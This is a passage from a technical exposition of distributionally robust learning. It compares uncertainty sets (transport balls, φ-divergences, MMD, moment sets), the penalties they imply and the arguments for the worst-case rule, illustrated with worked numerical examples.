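Most practitioners tune the penalty by cross-validation. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, observe that the appropriate radius depends on the problem and is rarely obvious in advance. Five-fold cross-validation divides the training data into five parts. For each candidate radius, the learner trains on four parts, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats this until it has held out each part once. It then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss.

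When the two risks are equal, a model whose radius was chosen by cross-validation is still the robust Bayes act for that radius. But cross-validation selects the radius by average loss on held-out data, which is not a worst-case criterion. The ball therefore no longer represents the distributions that the learner considered plausible beforehand, and nothing guarantees that its worst-case risk bounds the true loss. Cross-validation also cannot detect a future change in the data source, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data.

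Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues ran several experiments on how well the resulting models predict. They compared support vector machines with fixed labels, which have the usual norm penalty, with versions that have a finite cost κ for flipping a label.

The first experiment used pairs of similar handwritten digits, with 500 training images, about 12,000 test images and 100 random trials. With linear classifiers and an ℓ∞ cost on the inputs, κ = 0.25 gave the highest accuracy at every radius. Accuracy also stayed near its peak over a wider range of radii than with fixed labels, so the choice of radius mattered less. For classifiers with nonlinear kernels, cross-validation chose the settings. For 3 versus 8, allowing label flips raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian one.

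Another experiment used ten standard datasets of up to 1,000 points each, with three quarters for training and 100 random splits. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Averaging their results over the ten datasets gives these percentages:

| Cost on inputs | No penalty | Penalty, fixed labels | Penalty, labels can flip |
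|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| Euclidean | 81.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| ℓ1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 |

Allowing flips raised the score in 24 of the 30 comparisons with fixed labels, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all datasets. The penalty with fixed labels beat no penalty in 20 of 30 comparisons. The gains are small, and scores on some datasets had a standard deviation of about 7 points across the splits. The version with flips also had an advantage in tuning, because cross-validation could choose κ as well as r, and fixed labels were one of its options.

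They also retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network with five different penalties, three of which bound a worst-case risk over a transport ball. One of the three, the spectral norm, had the highest average precision (71.2%), but another had the lowest (70.4%). In all these experiments the training and test data came from the same source, so the results concern protection against overfitting, not against a change in the distribution.

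### Allowing for a change in the data source

A model trained at one hospital may be used at another. More data from the first hospital reduces the sampling error but does not bring the two hospitals' distributions closer. A radius that allows for this difference should therefore not shrink to zero as N grows.

Suppose future data in the first section's example with two training points may come from a distribution at a transportation cost of 0.5 from the training data. The guarantees are then 1.5 for the line and 0.65 for the constant prediction, so the learner should choose the constant.

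Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that most existing guarantees need the radius to vanish, which suits the method to overfitting but not to large shifts. They bound how much worse the trained model performs on the new distribution than the best model for that distribution. Their bound is the sum of three terms:

- a Lipschitz constant L times the distance from the new distribution to the ball of radius r around the old one
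- a cost of robustness that grows with r
- a remainder that does not depend on r.

For ordinary training, the first term is L times the whole shift and there is no second term. A larger radius helps only while it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. The remainder includes a sampling error of order 1/√N, if outcomes lie in a bounded region. It also includes the difference between the lowest losses achievable on the two distributions, which no choice of r can remove.

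If the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues recommend setting r to that size. If the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, a related method, robust satisficing, can have a better bound. It fixes an acceptable average loss and minimises the rate at which the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. For a convex loss on the whole space, this means choosing the model with the smallest Lipschitz constant among those with an acceptable training loss.

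The size of the shift is hard to measure from high-dimensional data. In the cube example, two independent samples of 10,000 points from the same distribution would typically be at least 0.48 apart, even though there is no shift. The learner needs to estimate the shift from something else, such as knowledge of how the measuring equipment differs between the two hospitals.

### Whether the penalty improves the chosen model

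A guarantee on the loss does not show that the robust model is better than the one from ordinary training. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) argues that the robust model is generally no better in large samples.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single weight. Near the best weight, the true expected loss exceeds its minimum by about ½H times the squared error in the weight, where H is the curvature. Ordinary training misses the best weight by a random error Y/√N, where Y has mean zero and variance s². The penalty adds a push rK, where K is a fixed number that depends on the problem. The excess loss is then

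½H · ( Y/√N + rK )²,

and its average is ½H · (s²/N + r²K²). The cross term averages to zero because the random error is as likely to point with the push as against it. With s = K = 1, N = 100 and r = 0.1, the penalty doubles the average excess from 0.005H to 0.01H.

If r shrinks faster than 1/√N, the penalty makes no difference to leading order. If r shrinks more slowly, the penalty's effect outweighs the random error, and the excess loss is of a larger order than with ordinary training. At the rate 1/√N, which the less conservative rules above recommend, the penalty's effect and the random error are of similar size. Lam proves that the penalty then makes the distribution of the excess loss worse, in the sense that the average of any increasing convex function of the excess loss is at least as high as with ordinary training. The result covers the Lipschitz penalty for convex losses.

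In some problems the penalty does not change the learner's choice for any N. Suppose a learner predicts every label with the same number a, and its loss is |a − y|. The Lipschitz constant is 1 for every a, so the penalty is always r and the robust Bayes act is the same as the choice from ordinary training. Fonseca and Junca mention such cases as a limitation of the method.

Lam's theorem assumes a fixed number of weights and a large sample, and Lam lists small samples and high dimensions among the exceptions. Another example shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose a learner estimates n means from N observations, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the vector of true means has length σ. A squared penalty shrinks the sample average towards zero, and the best amount of shrinkage lowers the mean squared error by a fraction n/(N + n).

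| Number of means n | Observations N | Largest reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 784 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 784 | 100 | 89% |

The learner doesn't know the best amount of shrinkage, so the actual gain will usually be smaller. For fixed n, the gain disappears as N grows, as the theorem predicts.

Experiments on other decision problems show a similar pattern. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) compares robust and ordinary solutions based on 2, 5 or 10 samples per stage. The robust solutions did better on average and varied less, but their advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. In an inventory problem, *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) reports higher average profits from a transport ball at every sample size tested, with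 50 trials for each.

The theorem also requires the penalty to be smooth at the best weights. The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so the theorem does not cover the Lasso-type penalty when some features are irrelevant, which is the case it suits best.

Some learners also want a reliable upper limit on the loss, and Lam accepts this as a reason to use a robust method when the stakes are high. For example, a learner may accept a slightly higher expected loss in exchange for 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.4.

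Lam's comparison assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution changes, ordinary training converges to the best weights for the old one, and the excess loss remains however large N becomes. A penalty can then reduce the excess to leading order if it pushes the weights towards the best ones for the new distribution, but it increases the excess if it pushes them away.

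## What other uncertainty sets penalise

The robust Bayes rule works with any uncertainty set Γ. If Γ contains the reference distribution, the worst-case risk is the average training loss plus the largest increase possible within Γ. For a transport ball and a convex loss on the whole space, that increase is the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Other sets allow different changes to the distribution, so their penalties depend on other features of the loss.

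The hinge loss max(0, 1 − 2x) is zero at the training points 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, but it has slope −2 below 0.5, so the worst-case risk over a transport ball of radius 0.1 is 0.2.

### Reweighting the training points

Suppose Nature can change the training points' probabilities but not their locations. The new probability of point i is then (1 + u_i)/N, where the u_i average to zero and none is below −1. A φ-divergence measures the size of this change as the average of φ(1 + u_i), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Taking φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence, which is the average of u_i², and φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

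Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the χ² penalty in a few lines. Let the training losses f_i have average m and standard deviation s. Because the u_i average to zero, reweighting raises the expected loss by the average of u_i · (f_i − m). If the average of u_i² is at most ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this increase to √ρ · s. Nature attains the limit with u_i = √ρ · (f_i − m)/s, provided that none of these values is below −1. The worst-case risk is then

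m + √ρ · s.

Other smooth divergences have the same penalty to first order, because φ is close to a parabola near 1. For a KL ball of radius ρ, the penalty is approximately √(2ρ) · s. The exact worst-case risk follows from a formula that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan. It implies that, for every λ > 0,

E_ν(f) ≤ λ · KL(ν, μ) + λ · log E_μ( e^(f/λ) ).

Replacing KL(ν, μ) with ρ and minimising over λ gives the worst-case risk.

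This penalty guards against a change in the proportions of different kinds of data. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's training data come from adults and 10% from children. One model has a loss of 0.1 on every adult and 0.8 on every child, for an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Another has a loss of 0.2 on everyone. With ρ = 0.25, the uncertainty set allows the share of children to rise to 25%, so the first model's worst-case risk is 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.275. The second model's is still 0.2, so a robust learner picks it.

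Penalising the standard deviation directly usually makes training a non-convex problem, even if the loss is convex in the model's weights. The worst-case risk remains convex because it is a supremum of convex functions, one for each reweighting. Duchi and Namkoong therefore use the χ² ball as a practical way to penalise variance. In their classification experiments, this improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

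With ρ = 1.645²/N, the penalty equals 1.645 · s/√N, the margin of sampling error that the central limit theorem gives for one model fixed in advance. Duchi and Namkoong shrink the radius at this 1/N rate. Under their conditions, the worst-case risk of the trained model is then an upper bound on its true expected loss with high probability, up to a term of order 1/N.

That extra term matters when data are scarce, because the penalty depends only on the losses at the training points. In the hinge-loss example, the expected loss is zero under every reweighting. The same is true of the line through both training points in the first section's example, so a learner who guards only against reweighting picks that line. A learner with a transport ball of radius 0.1 picks the constant prediction instead.

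### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, reweighting may not change the learner's choice at all. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let e be the error rate on the training data. The standard deviation of this loss is √(e(1 − e)), so the worst-case error rate over a χ² ball is

e + √ρ · √(e(1 − e))

until it reaches 1. This increases with e, so the model with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the two rates rank models in the same order for φ-divergences in general, as long as the worst-case rate is below 1.

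Learners usually train with a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, but Hu, Niu and colleagues show that this need not help. If the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any function, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. With limited data and a restricted class of models, each stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The KL formula shows why, since minimising the worst-case risk at the optimal λ amounts to minimising the average of e^(f/λ), which grows much faster than f. With λ = 1, a training point with a loss of 5 has about 148 times the weight of a point with zero loss.

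A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers in the training data. It may still improve robustness in regression, because the learner usually trains and tests with the same loss, but Hu, Niu and colleagues conclude that it does more harm than good in classification.

They attribute the problem partly to an overly flexible uncertainty set and propose restricting the shift with structural assumptions. The hospital example shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the first model's error rate is 0.1 for adults and 0.8 for children, and the second model's is 0.2 for both. If Nature can reweight individual patients with ρ = 0.25, the worst-case error rates are 36% for the first model and 40% for the second, so the first still ranks higher. If Nature can change only the shares of adults and children, the worst-case rates are 27.5% and 20%, and the order reverses.

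### Contamination and total variation

A contamination set allows a share ε of the data to come from any distribution at all. It contains every mixture (1 − ε)μ + εν, where ν is arbitrary. Berger and Berliner used the same construction for priors. To maximise the expected loss, Nature concentrates ν where the loss is highest, so the worst-case risk is

(1 − ε) · E_μ(f) + ε · sup f.

The penalty is ε times the difference between the highest possible loss and the average training loss. If the loss is unbounded, the penalty is infinite.

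A total-variation ball is slightly larger than the contamination set. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so within a radius r, Nature can move probability r from any outcomes to any others. It takes this probability from the outcomes with the lowest losses, whereas contamination removes the same fraction from every outcome. Suppose the training losses are 0.6, 0 and 0, the highest possible loss is 1, and ε = r = 0.1. The worst-case expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 under contamination and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 under total variation.

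Total variation is the φ-divergence with φ(t) = |t − 1|/2. Because φ grows only linearly, a distribution can put probability outside the sample and still have finite divergence from the empirical distribution. The same is true of the likelihood divergence, which is the KL divergence with its two arguments exchanged. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) proves that on a compact space Nature can attain the worst case with at most one outcome outside the sample, and that this outcome has the highest possible loss, regardless of its distance from the data.

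Many papers also require Nature's distribution to put all its probability on the sample points, so these sets contain only reweightings of the sample. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the same restriction for two sets used in financial planning.

A φ-divergence ball around the empirical distribution μ can contain a continuous true distribution P only if it contains every distribution. This is because P gives zero probability to the training points, so its divergence from μ is as large as possible. *3D-Learning* (2026) similarly criticises KL balls because their protection fails when test data fall outside the range of the training data.

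A useful bound on the expected loss of the models under consideration can hold even if the ball does not contain P. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Lam that if the radius of the likelihood ball shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the worst-case risk gives the least conservative confidence bound on the expected loss as N grows.

Outliers in the training data are a separate problem from outliers in future data. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if a fraction r of the training data come from an arbitrary source, the uncontaminated distribution is within total-variation distance r of the distribution that generated the data, so a suitable ball can contain it. But the robust Bayes act minimises the worst-case expected loss over the ball, and the worst-case distribution puts more weight on high losses, including those of the outliers. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust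 statistics instead optimise for the best distribution in the set, which can give outliers less weight.

### Sets defined by moments

A mean-shift set contains every distribution whose mean is within r of the sample mean. If the loss is affine, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, its expectation depends only on the mean, so

E_ν(f) − E_μ(f) = ⟨w, mean of ν − mean of μ⟩ ≤ r · ‖w‖_*.

Shifting the mean in the steepest direction attains the bound. The penalty is the same as for a transport ball whose ground cost is the same norm, although the mean-shift set is much larger. Moving probability an average distance of at most r moves the mean by at most r, so the transport ball lies inside the mean-shift set.

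For other convex losses, the two sets give very different results. In the hinge-loss example, where the sample mean is 0.8, Nature can put half the probability at 0.8 − t and half at 0.8 + t without changing the mean. The expected loss then grows without limit as t increases.

Fixing the variance as well prevents this. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the set with a given mean and covariance a Chebyshev set, and the set with only a given mean a Markov set. Scarf's newsvendor problem used a set of the Chebyshev type. For a distribution with mean m and variance s²,

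E( max(0, k − x) ) = ½ · ( E|k − x| + k − m ) ≤ ½ · ( √(s² + (k − m)²) + k − m ),

because the average of |k − x| is at most its root mean square. The hinge loss is 2 · max(0, 0.5 − x), and the data have m = 0.8 and s² = 0.0267. The bound is therefore √0.1167 − 0.3, or about 0.042. Nature attains it by putting probability 0.061 at 0.158 and the rest at 0.842.

In general, the penalty for a Chebyshev set is the smallest average gap, over the training data, between the loss and a quadratic function that lies above it everywhere. All distributions in the set give such a quadratic the same expectation, so none can have an expected loss higher than the quadratic's expectation.

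Moment sets can contain a continuous P, but they do not shrink to a single distribution as the learner collects more data. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets always include some that ample data would rule out. In the example, a million training points with the same mean and variance would still give a worst-case risk of 0.042.

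### Kernel distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions using a kernel k(x, x′), which gives each function f a length ‖f‖_k (see the section on computing Lipschitz constants). The MMD between two distributions is the largest difference between the expectations of f under them, over all functions f of length at most 1.

The rescaling argument that gave the Lipschitz bound works for this length too, so Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, obtain

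worst-case risk ≤ E_μ(f) + r · ‖f‖_k.

The bound would be an equality if Nature could add any function of length r to the function that represents μ, which is the average of the bumps k(x, ·). But some of the resulting functions do not represent probability distributions, so the bound can be loose.

An MMD ball can contain a continuous P, and the radius it needs does not depend on the number of features. For a Gaussian kernel, Staib and Jegelka's bound shows that a radius of

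2/√N + √(2 log(1/η)/N)

is enough with probability at least 1 − η. With N = 10,000 and η = 5%, this is 0.044, while the largest possible MMD is √2. In the earlier example of a cube with 784 dimensions, the transport ball needed a radius of at least 0.48 out of a possible 1.

The penalty is large or infinite for many losses because their RKHS norm is large or infinite. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between μ and any other distribution ν is at most √2, so replacing a share r/√2 of μ with ν moves it by at most r. The MMD ball of radius r around μ therefore contains the whole contamination set with ε = r/√2. If the loss is unbounded above, as the hinge loss is, the worst-case risk over the ball is infinite.

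The penalty also applies to the loss, whereas kernel methods usually penalise the length of the model h. Staib and Jegelka connect the two penalties for squared error when the labels are given exactly by a function h₀. They prove that the length of a product of two functions, measured with a Gaussian kernel narrower by a factor of √2, is at most the product of their lengths. The length of (h − h₀)² is therefore at most the squared length of h − h₀. This gives a new proof of a known type of guarantee for kernel ridge regression.

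### A general family of penalties

Transport distance with a metric cost and MMD are both integral probability metrics, meaning that each is the largest difference in expectations over a family F of test functions. Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, shows that the penalty for each such metric is r times the smallest factor by which the closed convex hull of F must be scaled to contain the loss f. Adding a constant to the loss does not affect the increase that Nature can cause, so one can first subtract whichever constant gives the lowest penalty.

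| Metric | Test functions | Penalty per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | Lipschitz constant |
| MMD | kernel length at most 1 | kernel length |
| Total variation, doubled | values between −1 and 1 | half the range of the loss |
| Fisher | mean square at most 1 | standard deviation |
| Sobolev | mean squared gradient at most 1 | root mean square of the gradient |

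The last two rows need a distribution to average over. If this is the empirical distribution, the Fisher metric is the square root of the χ²-divergence, so its ball again contains only reweightings of the training points. The Sobolev ball then contains only μ, because a function can have zero gradient at every training point and still take very different values at them. The Sobolev ball can include new inputs only if the averages also cover the space between the training points.

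These penalties are upper bounds on the increase in risk. On compact spaces, Husain also gives an exact formula. Split the loss into two functions, f = f₁ + f₂. Nature cannot raise the expectation of f₁ above its highest value, and can raise that of f₂ by at most its penalty. The increase is therefore at most

sup f₁ − E_μ(f₁) + r · (penalty of f₂ per unit of radius),

and the smallest value over all splits is exact. Husain's example is the loss sin(2t) + t, with normally distributed data centred at 0 and a transport ball of radius 1. The Lipschitz constant is 3. Splitting off sin(2t) gives 1 for the wave and 1 for the straight line, so the true increase is at most 2 and the slack is at least 1. For the earlier loss with a peak and r = ¼, taking f₁ = f gives 1/3, which is exactly the increase that Nature can achieve.

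### The sets compared

The table below applies each set to the hinge-loss example, first with inputs between 0 and 2, then with unbounded inputs. The radius or contaminated share is 0.1, except for the Chebyshev set, which uses the sample mean and variance. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each set, so whether a value is zero or infinite is more informative than its size.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case risk, inputs in [0, 2] | Worst-case risk, any input |
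|---|---|---|
| KL or χ² ball | 0 | 0 |
| Contamination or total variation | 0.1 | infinite |
| Mean within 0.1 of the sample mean | 0.65 | infinite |
| Sample mean and variance | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | at least 0.13 | infinite |
| Transport ball, plain distance | 0.167 | 0.2 |

The KL and χ² balls contain no distributions that put mass on the steep region. The values for the contamination and total-variation sets depend on the highest loss but not on how far it is from the data. They would be the same if the training points were moved to 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, while the value for the transport ball on [0, 2] would fall from 0.167 to 0.0625.

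The sets also differ in the failures they address:

| Uncertainty set | Distributions it admits | What it penalises | Can it contain a continuous P? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL or χ² ball | reweightings of the sample | standard deviation of the training losses, to first order | no | changed proportions |
| Contamination or total variation | the sample with a small share replaced by anything | highest possible loss | only if it contains every distribution | arbitrary outliers in future data |
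| Mean-shift set | any distribution with a mean near the sample mean | dual norm of the weights, for an affine loss | yes | a shift in the average |
| Chebyshev set | any distribution with the given mean and variance | gap between the loss and a quadratic above it | yes, if the moments match | an unknown shape of distribution |
| MMD ball | distributions with similar kernel averages | at most the kernel length of the loss | yes | new inputs and changed proportions |
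| Transport ball | distributions reachable at a limited average cost | at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss | yes | new inputs near the data |

A transport ball also allows group proportions to change, but it allows less change the farther apart the groups are. If adults and children have very different inputs, raising the share of children from 10% to 25% may put the distribution outside the transport ball, whereas a χ² ball limits such changes regardless of the distance between the groups.

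### Smoothing in control problems

The difference between moving and reweighting also matters when earlier decisions affect later ones. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) studies the value function, which gives the highest expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. Learning algorithms often approximate this function, which is easier if it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Without robustness, it may not have one, even when the rewards and the dynamics do.

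In one case of their example, the state x is between 0 and 1 and doubles at each step until it reaches 1. The reward is zero up to x = ½ and √x − √½ above it, and the discount factor is about 0.71. The value function is then √x, which is infinitely steep at zero.

Nature now chooses the distribution of the next state from a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around the predicted one, to minimise the total reward. From any state below δ/2, it can move the next state to zero, where there is never any reward. The value function is therefore flat near zero, where it used to be steepest. Wang and Blanchet prove that, under suitable conditions, the value function is locally Lipschitz for every positive δ, with a Lipschitz bound that grows in proportion to 1/δ as δ shrinks.

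A KL ball has no effect in this example. The predicted next state is a single point, and reweighting a single point changes nothing, so the value function is still √x. Wang and Blanchet conclude that the smoothing is specific to Wasserstein uncertainty. The contrast with KL is clear, but the claim may be too narrow. Their proof relies on the triangle inequality, on nearby states having nearby predictions, and on the worst case changing gradually with the radius. In this example, an MMD ball with a Gaussian kernel has all three properties, so it should smooth the value function too.

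### Sets that move and reweight

Some recent uncertainty sets let Nature both move and reweight outcomes. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues attach a weight to each outcome, initially 1, and treat a change of weight as another kind of transport. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives one such cost, which is w times the ground cost for moving an outcome of weight w, plus φ(w) for changing its weight from 1 to w. The weights must still average 1.

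For a convex loss L-Lipschitz on the whole space, with φ(w) = (w − 1)² and distance as the ground cost, the penalty has a simple form. Let L be the Lipschitz constant exactly. If Nature spends ρ of its budget on reweighting, this adds √ρ · s to the average loss m, and spending the rest on movement adds L(r − ρ). The best division has √ρ = s/(2L), so the worst-case risk is

m + rL + s²/(4L),

provided that r is at least s²/(4L²) and no weight becomes negative. This set therefore penalises both the Lipschitz constant and the variance of the training losses. With training points at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and r = 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.41, compared with 0.40 for movement alone and 0.29 for reweighting alone. With the points at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the variance is zero and the value is 0.2, as for the transport ball.

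*Cross-Dock Door Design under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar combination to plan a freight terminal. Its worst-case scenarios become more adverse and receive more weight.

The Sinkhorn ball combines the two operations differently. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues show that it is equivalent to replacing each training point with a cloud of outcomes, densest near the point, and letting Nature reweight the outcomes within each cloud. The cloud around 0.6 extends past 0.5, so reweighting can now raise the expected hinge loss above zero.

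Combining transport with KL can also make a set more restrictive. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) measures the distance between two distributions by a weighted sum of their Wasserstein distance and their KL divergence. This is meant to exclude distributions that give rare extreme events far more probability than the reference distribution does. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability outside the support of the reference distribution, so a ball around a sample again contains only reweightings of that sample. In the hinge-loss example, the worst-case risk over this ball is zero.

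## Whether the equivalence justifies this uncertainty set

Different uncertainty sets lead to different penalties, so anyone who defends the Lipschitz penalty as robust needs a reason to choose the transport ball. The full defence goes like this:

1. A learner who is uncertain about the distribution should minimise the worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions.
2. That set should be a transport ball of radius r around the training data.
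3. For a convex loss on the whole space, the worst-case risk over the ball equals the average training loss plus r times the Lipschitz constant.
4. The learner should therefore train with a Lipschitz penalty of weight r.

The equality is a theorem, and it justifies Lipschitz regularisation for anyone who already accepts the worst-case rule and the transport ball, but it does not support either assumption. Cranko and colleagues conclude only that the penalty corresponds to a transport ball in many cases.

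### From the set to the penalty, or back

In their 2020 preprint, Cranko and colleagues give two reasons to look for an equality between the regularised risk and the worst-case risk. The regularised risk is often easier to work with, and the equality gives an interpretation to a penalty that many people already use.

One argument justifies the uncertainty set first and derives the penalty from it. Suppose a laboratory knows from calibration tests that a new instrument's readings will differ from the old one's by 0.1 on average, in unknown directions. Pairing each old reading with the new one gives a transport plan with a cost of 0.1. Sampling error aside, the new data must therefore lie in a ball of that radius, which gives the laboratory a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on how well the penalty works. But the laboratory probably knows other things too. If readings must lie between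 0 and 2, the worst-case risk in the hinge-loss example with points at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 falls from 0.2 to 0.167, and the penalty is no longer exact.

The other argument starts from the fact that Lipschitz penalties often improve predictions. The transport ball would explain this if it described the learner's actual uncertainty. This is an inference to an explanation, so it is weak if other explanations fit equally well.

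A learner who adopts the ball because its penalty predicts well, and then recommends the penalty because it is robust over the ball, is reasoning in a circle. The appeal to robustness adds no evidence beyond the predictive success. The reasoning is also circular when a learner picks r by cross-validation and then describes the ball of that radius as the set of plausible distributions.

### Axioms for the worst-case rule

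Kuhn and colleagues describe the maxmin expected utility theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) as a theoretical basis for distributionally robust optimisation. The theory gives axioms under which a person's preferences among acts follow a worst-case rule. Two of these axioms distinguish it from ordinary expected utility.

Certainty independence requires that someone who prefers act a to act b still prefers a when a coin toss decides whether to replace the chosen act with a sure result, which is the same for both acts. Expected utility theory requires this for every shared replacement, including uncertain ones.

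Under uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions, a bet on red and a bet on blue may seem equally unattractive. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a one-half chance of winning regardless of the urn's contents.

The remaining axioms are more routine. One of them, monotonicity, requires an act to be at least as good as another if its result is at least as good at every outcome. A person satisfies all the axioms exactly when they rank acts by worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions, and their preferences determine that set uniquely.

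The axioms support the worst-case rule for people who find them compelling, but they are not a reason to choose any particular set. The set describes preferences the learner already has. To find out whether it is a transport ball, we would need to know how the learner ranks losses of every shape, not just that they prefer flat linear models to steep ones.

Minimax methods also have problems, for which Grünwald and Dawid refer to Berger's textbook. A well-known one is that the rule ignores how plausible each member of the set is. Suppose Γ consists of two distributions and their mixtures. The first model has an expected loss of 0.30 under both distributions, and the second has 0.31 under one and 0.05 under the other. The rule selects the first model, however unlikely the learner thinks the distribution that gives the second model a loss of 0.31 is.

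### Deciding before and after seeing the input

Grünwald and Dawid also warn that a known conflict between maximum-entropy inference and Bayesian updating carries over to their framework. They quote a referee who said they had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality" instead of resolving it.

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give a small example of how worst-case decisions can change with new information. An agent observes X and must then guess Y, each of which is 0 or 1. A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. The agent knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, so the uncertainty set contains every joint distribution with that property.

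Before seeing X, the agent's best plan is to guess 1 regardless of X, for an expected loss of 1/3. If the agent then sees X = 0 and conditions every distribution in the set on it, the probability of Y = 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, because the set allows any relation between X and Y. The minimax choice is now a coin toss, with an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens if X = 1, so the agent knows in advance that the observation will change the decision.

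A transport ball has this problem in an extreme form. Suppose transport can't change labels, both labels occur in the training data, and a new input x arrives. For any positive radius r, the ball contains a distribution that moves a little probability to x from a training point labelled +1, which makes the label certain to be +1 given x, and another that does the same from a point labelled −1. A learner who conditions the ball on x must therefore allow the probability of +1 to be either 0 or 1. With the hinge loss, the minimax score is then 0 for every new input, whatever else the training data contain.

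Grünwald and Halpern reply that the two decisions belong to different games. In one, an adversary chooses the distribution before anyone sees X, while in the other the adversary chooses it after seeing X. The minimax plan is an equilibrium strategy in its own game, which they regard as a possible justification for using it.

They also prove, for finite problems, that the two decisions can agree if the set contains every distribution that combines a permitted distribution of X with permitted conditional distributions of Y, chosen separately for each value of X. A transport ball does not have this property, because a single limit on total transport applies to all the inputs together. Making the label wrong at one new input uses almost none of this limit, so the ball can allow that change at any one input without allowing it at all of them.

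Training a model and then using it resembles the game in which the adversary moves first. The learner selects h before the input arrives, and the data source does not react to the input. The worst-case rule is then consistent for choosing h, provided the learner doesn't reapply it to each new input.

### Many sets with the same penalty

Even if the worst-case rule is right, the Lipschitz penalty does not determine the uncertainty set. Suppose we start with a transport ball whose cost is a norm, and keep only the distributions within a total-variation distance of one in a million from μ. The probability of every event is then almost exactly its frequency in the training data. This much smaller set still has the same worst-case risk as the full ball for every convex loss on the whole space.

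An upper limit on the share of probability that Nature can move makes no difference, because Nature can still approach the full penalty by moving a vanishing share very far. In the hinge-loss example with points at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and r = 0.1, moving one millionth of the probability from 0.2 a distance of 100,000 to the left raises the average loss to 0.4, the same as for the full ball.

Replacing one in a million with one in a billion again leaves the penalty unchanged. There is no smallest set that produces the penalty, because the only distribution in all these sets is μ itself, and a set containing only μ produces no penalty.

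The set can also be larger than the ball. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss at the mean of the data never exceeds the average loss over the data, so adding a point mass at the mean to the ball cannot raise the worst-case risk of any convex loss. For the same three points, this point mass is at 0.6 and has a transportation cost of 0.267 from μ, well outside the ball of radius 0.1.

With a non-convex loss, the worst-case risk can differ between these sets. For the loss with a peak, with uniform data and r = ¼, the worst-case risk over the full ball is 1. Over the set limited to one in a million, it is at most 0.667001, because the loss always lies between 0 and 1. The regularised risk is 1.667, so it equals neither worst-case risk.

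The full ball might be preferable for other reasons, such as its coverage. When μ is an empirical distribution, the ball can contain a continuous true distribution, which the total-variation limit rules out. This reason for choosing the ball does not depend on the popularity of the Lipschitz penalty.

### Which penalties count as robustness

For non-convex losses, no choice of uncertainty set makes the equality hold in general. In an earlier example, the regularised risk was lower for a constant loss of 1.2 than for a peaked loss that never exceeds 1. The peaked loss has the lower expectation under every distribution, so a robust Bayes learner would choose it with any uncertainty set. The regularised risk therefore violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's monotonicity axiom in this example. This matters for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex in the input.

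Monotonicity therefore restricts which penalties can represent a worst case over a fixed set. The restriction disappears if the set may depend on the model. Fonseca and Junca prove that any non-negative penalty then has a robust interpretation, as long as each model's possible losses form an interval with no upper limit.

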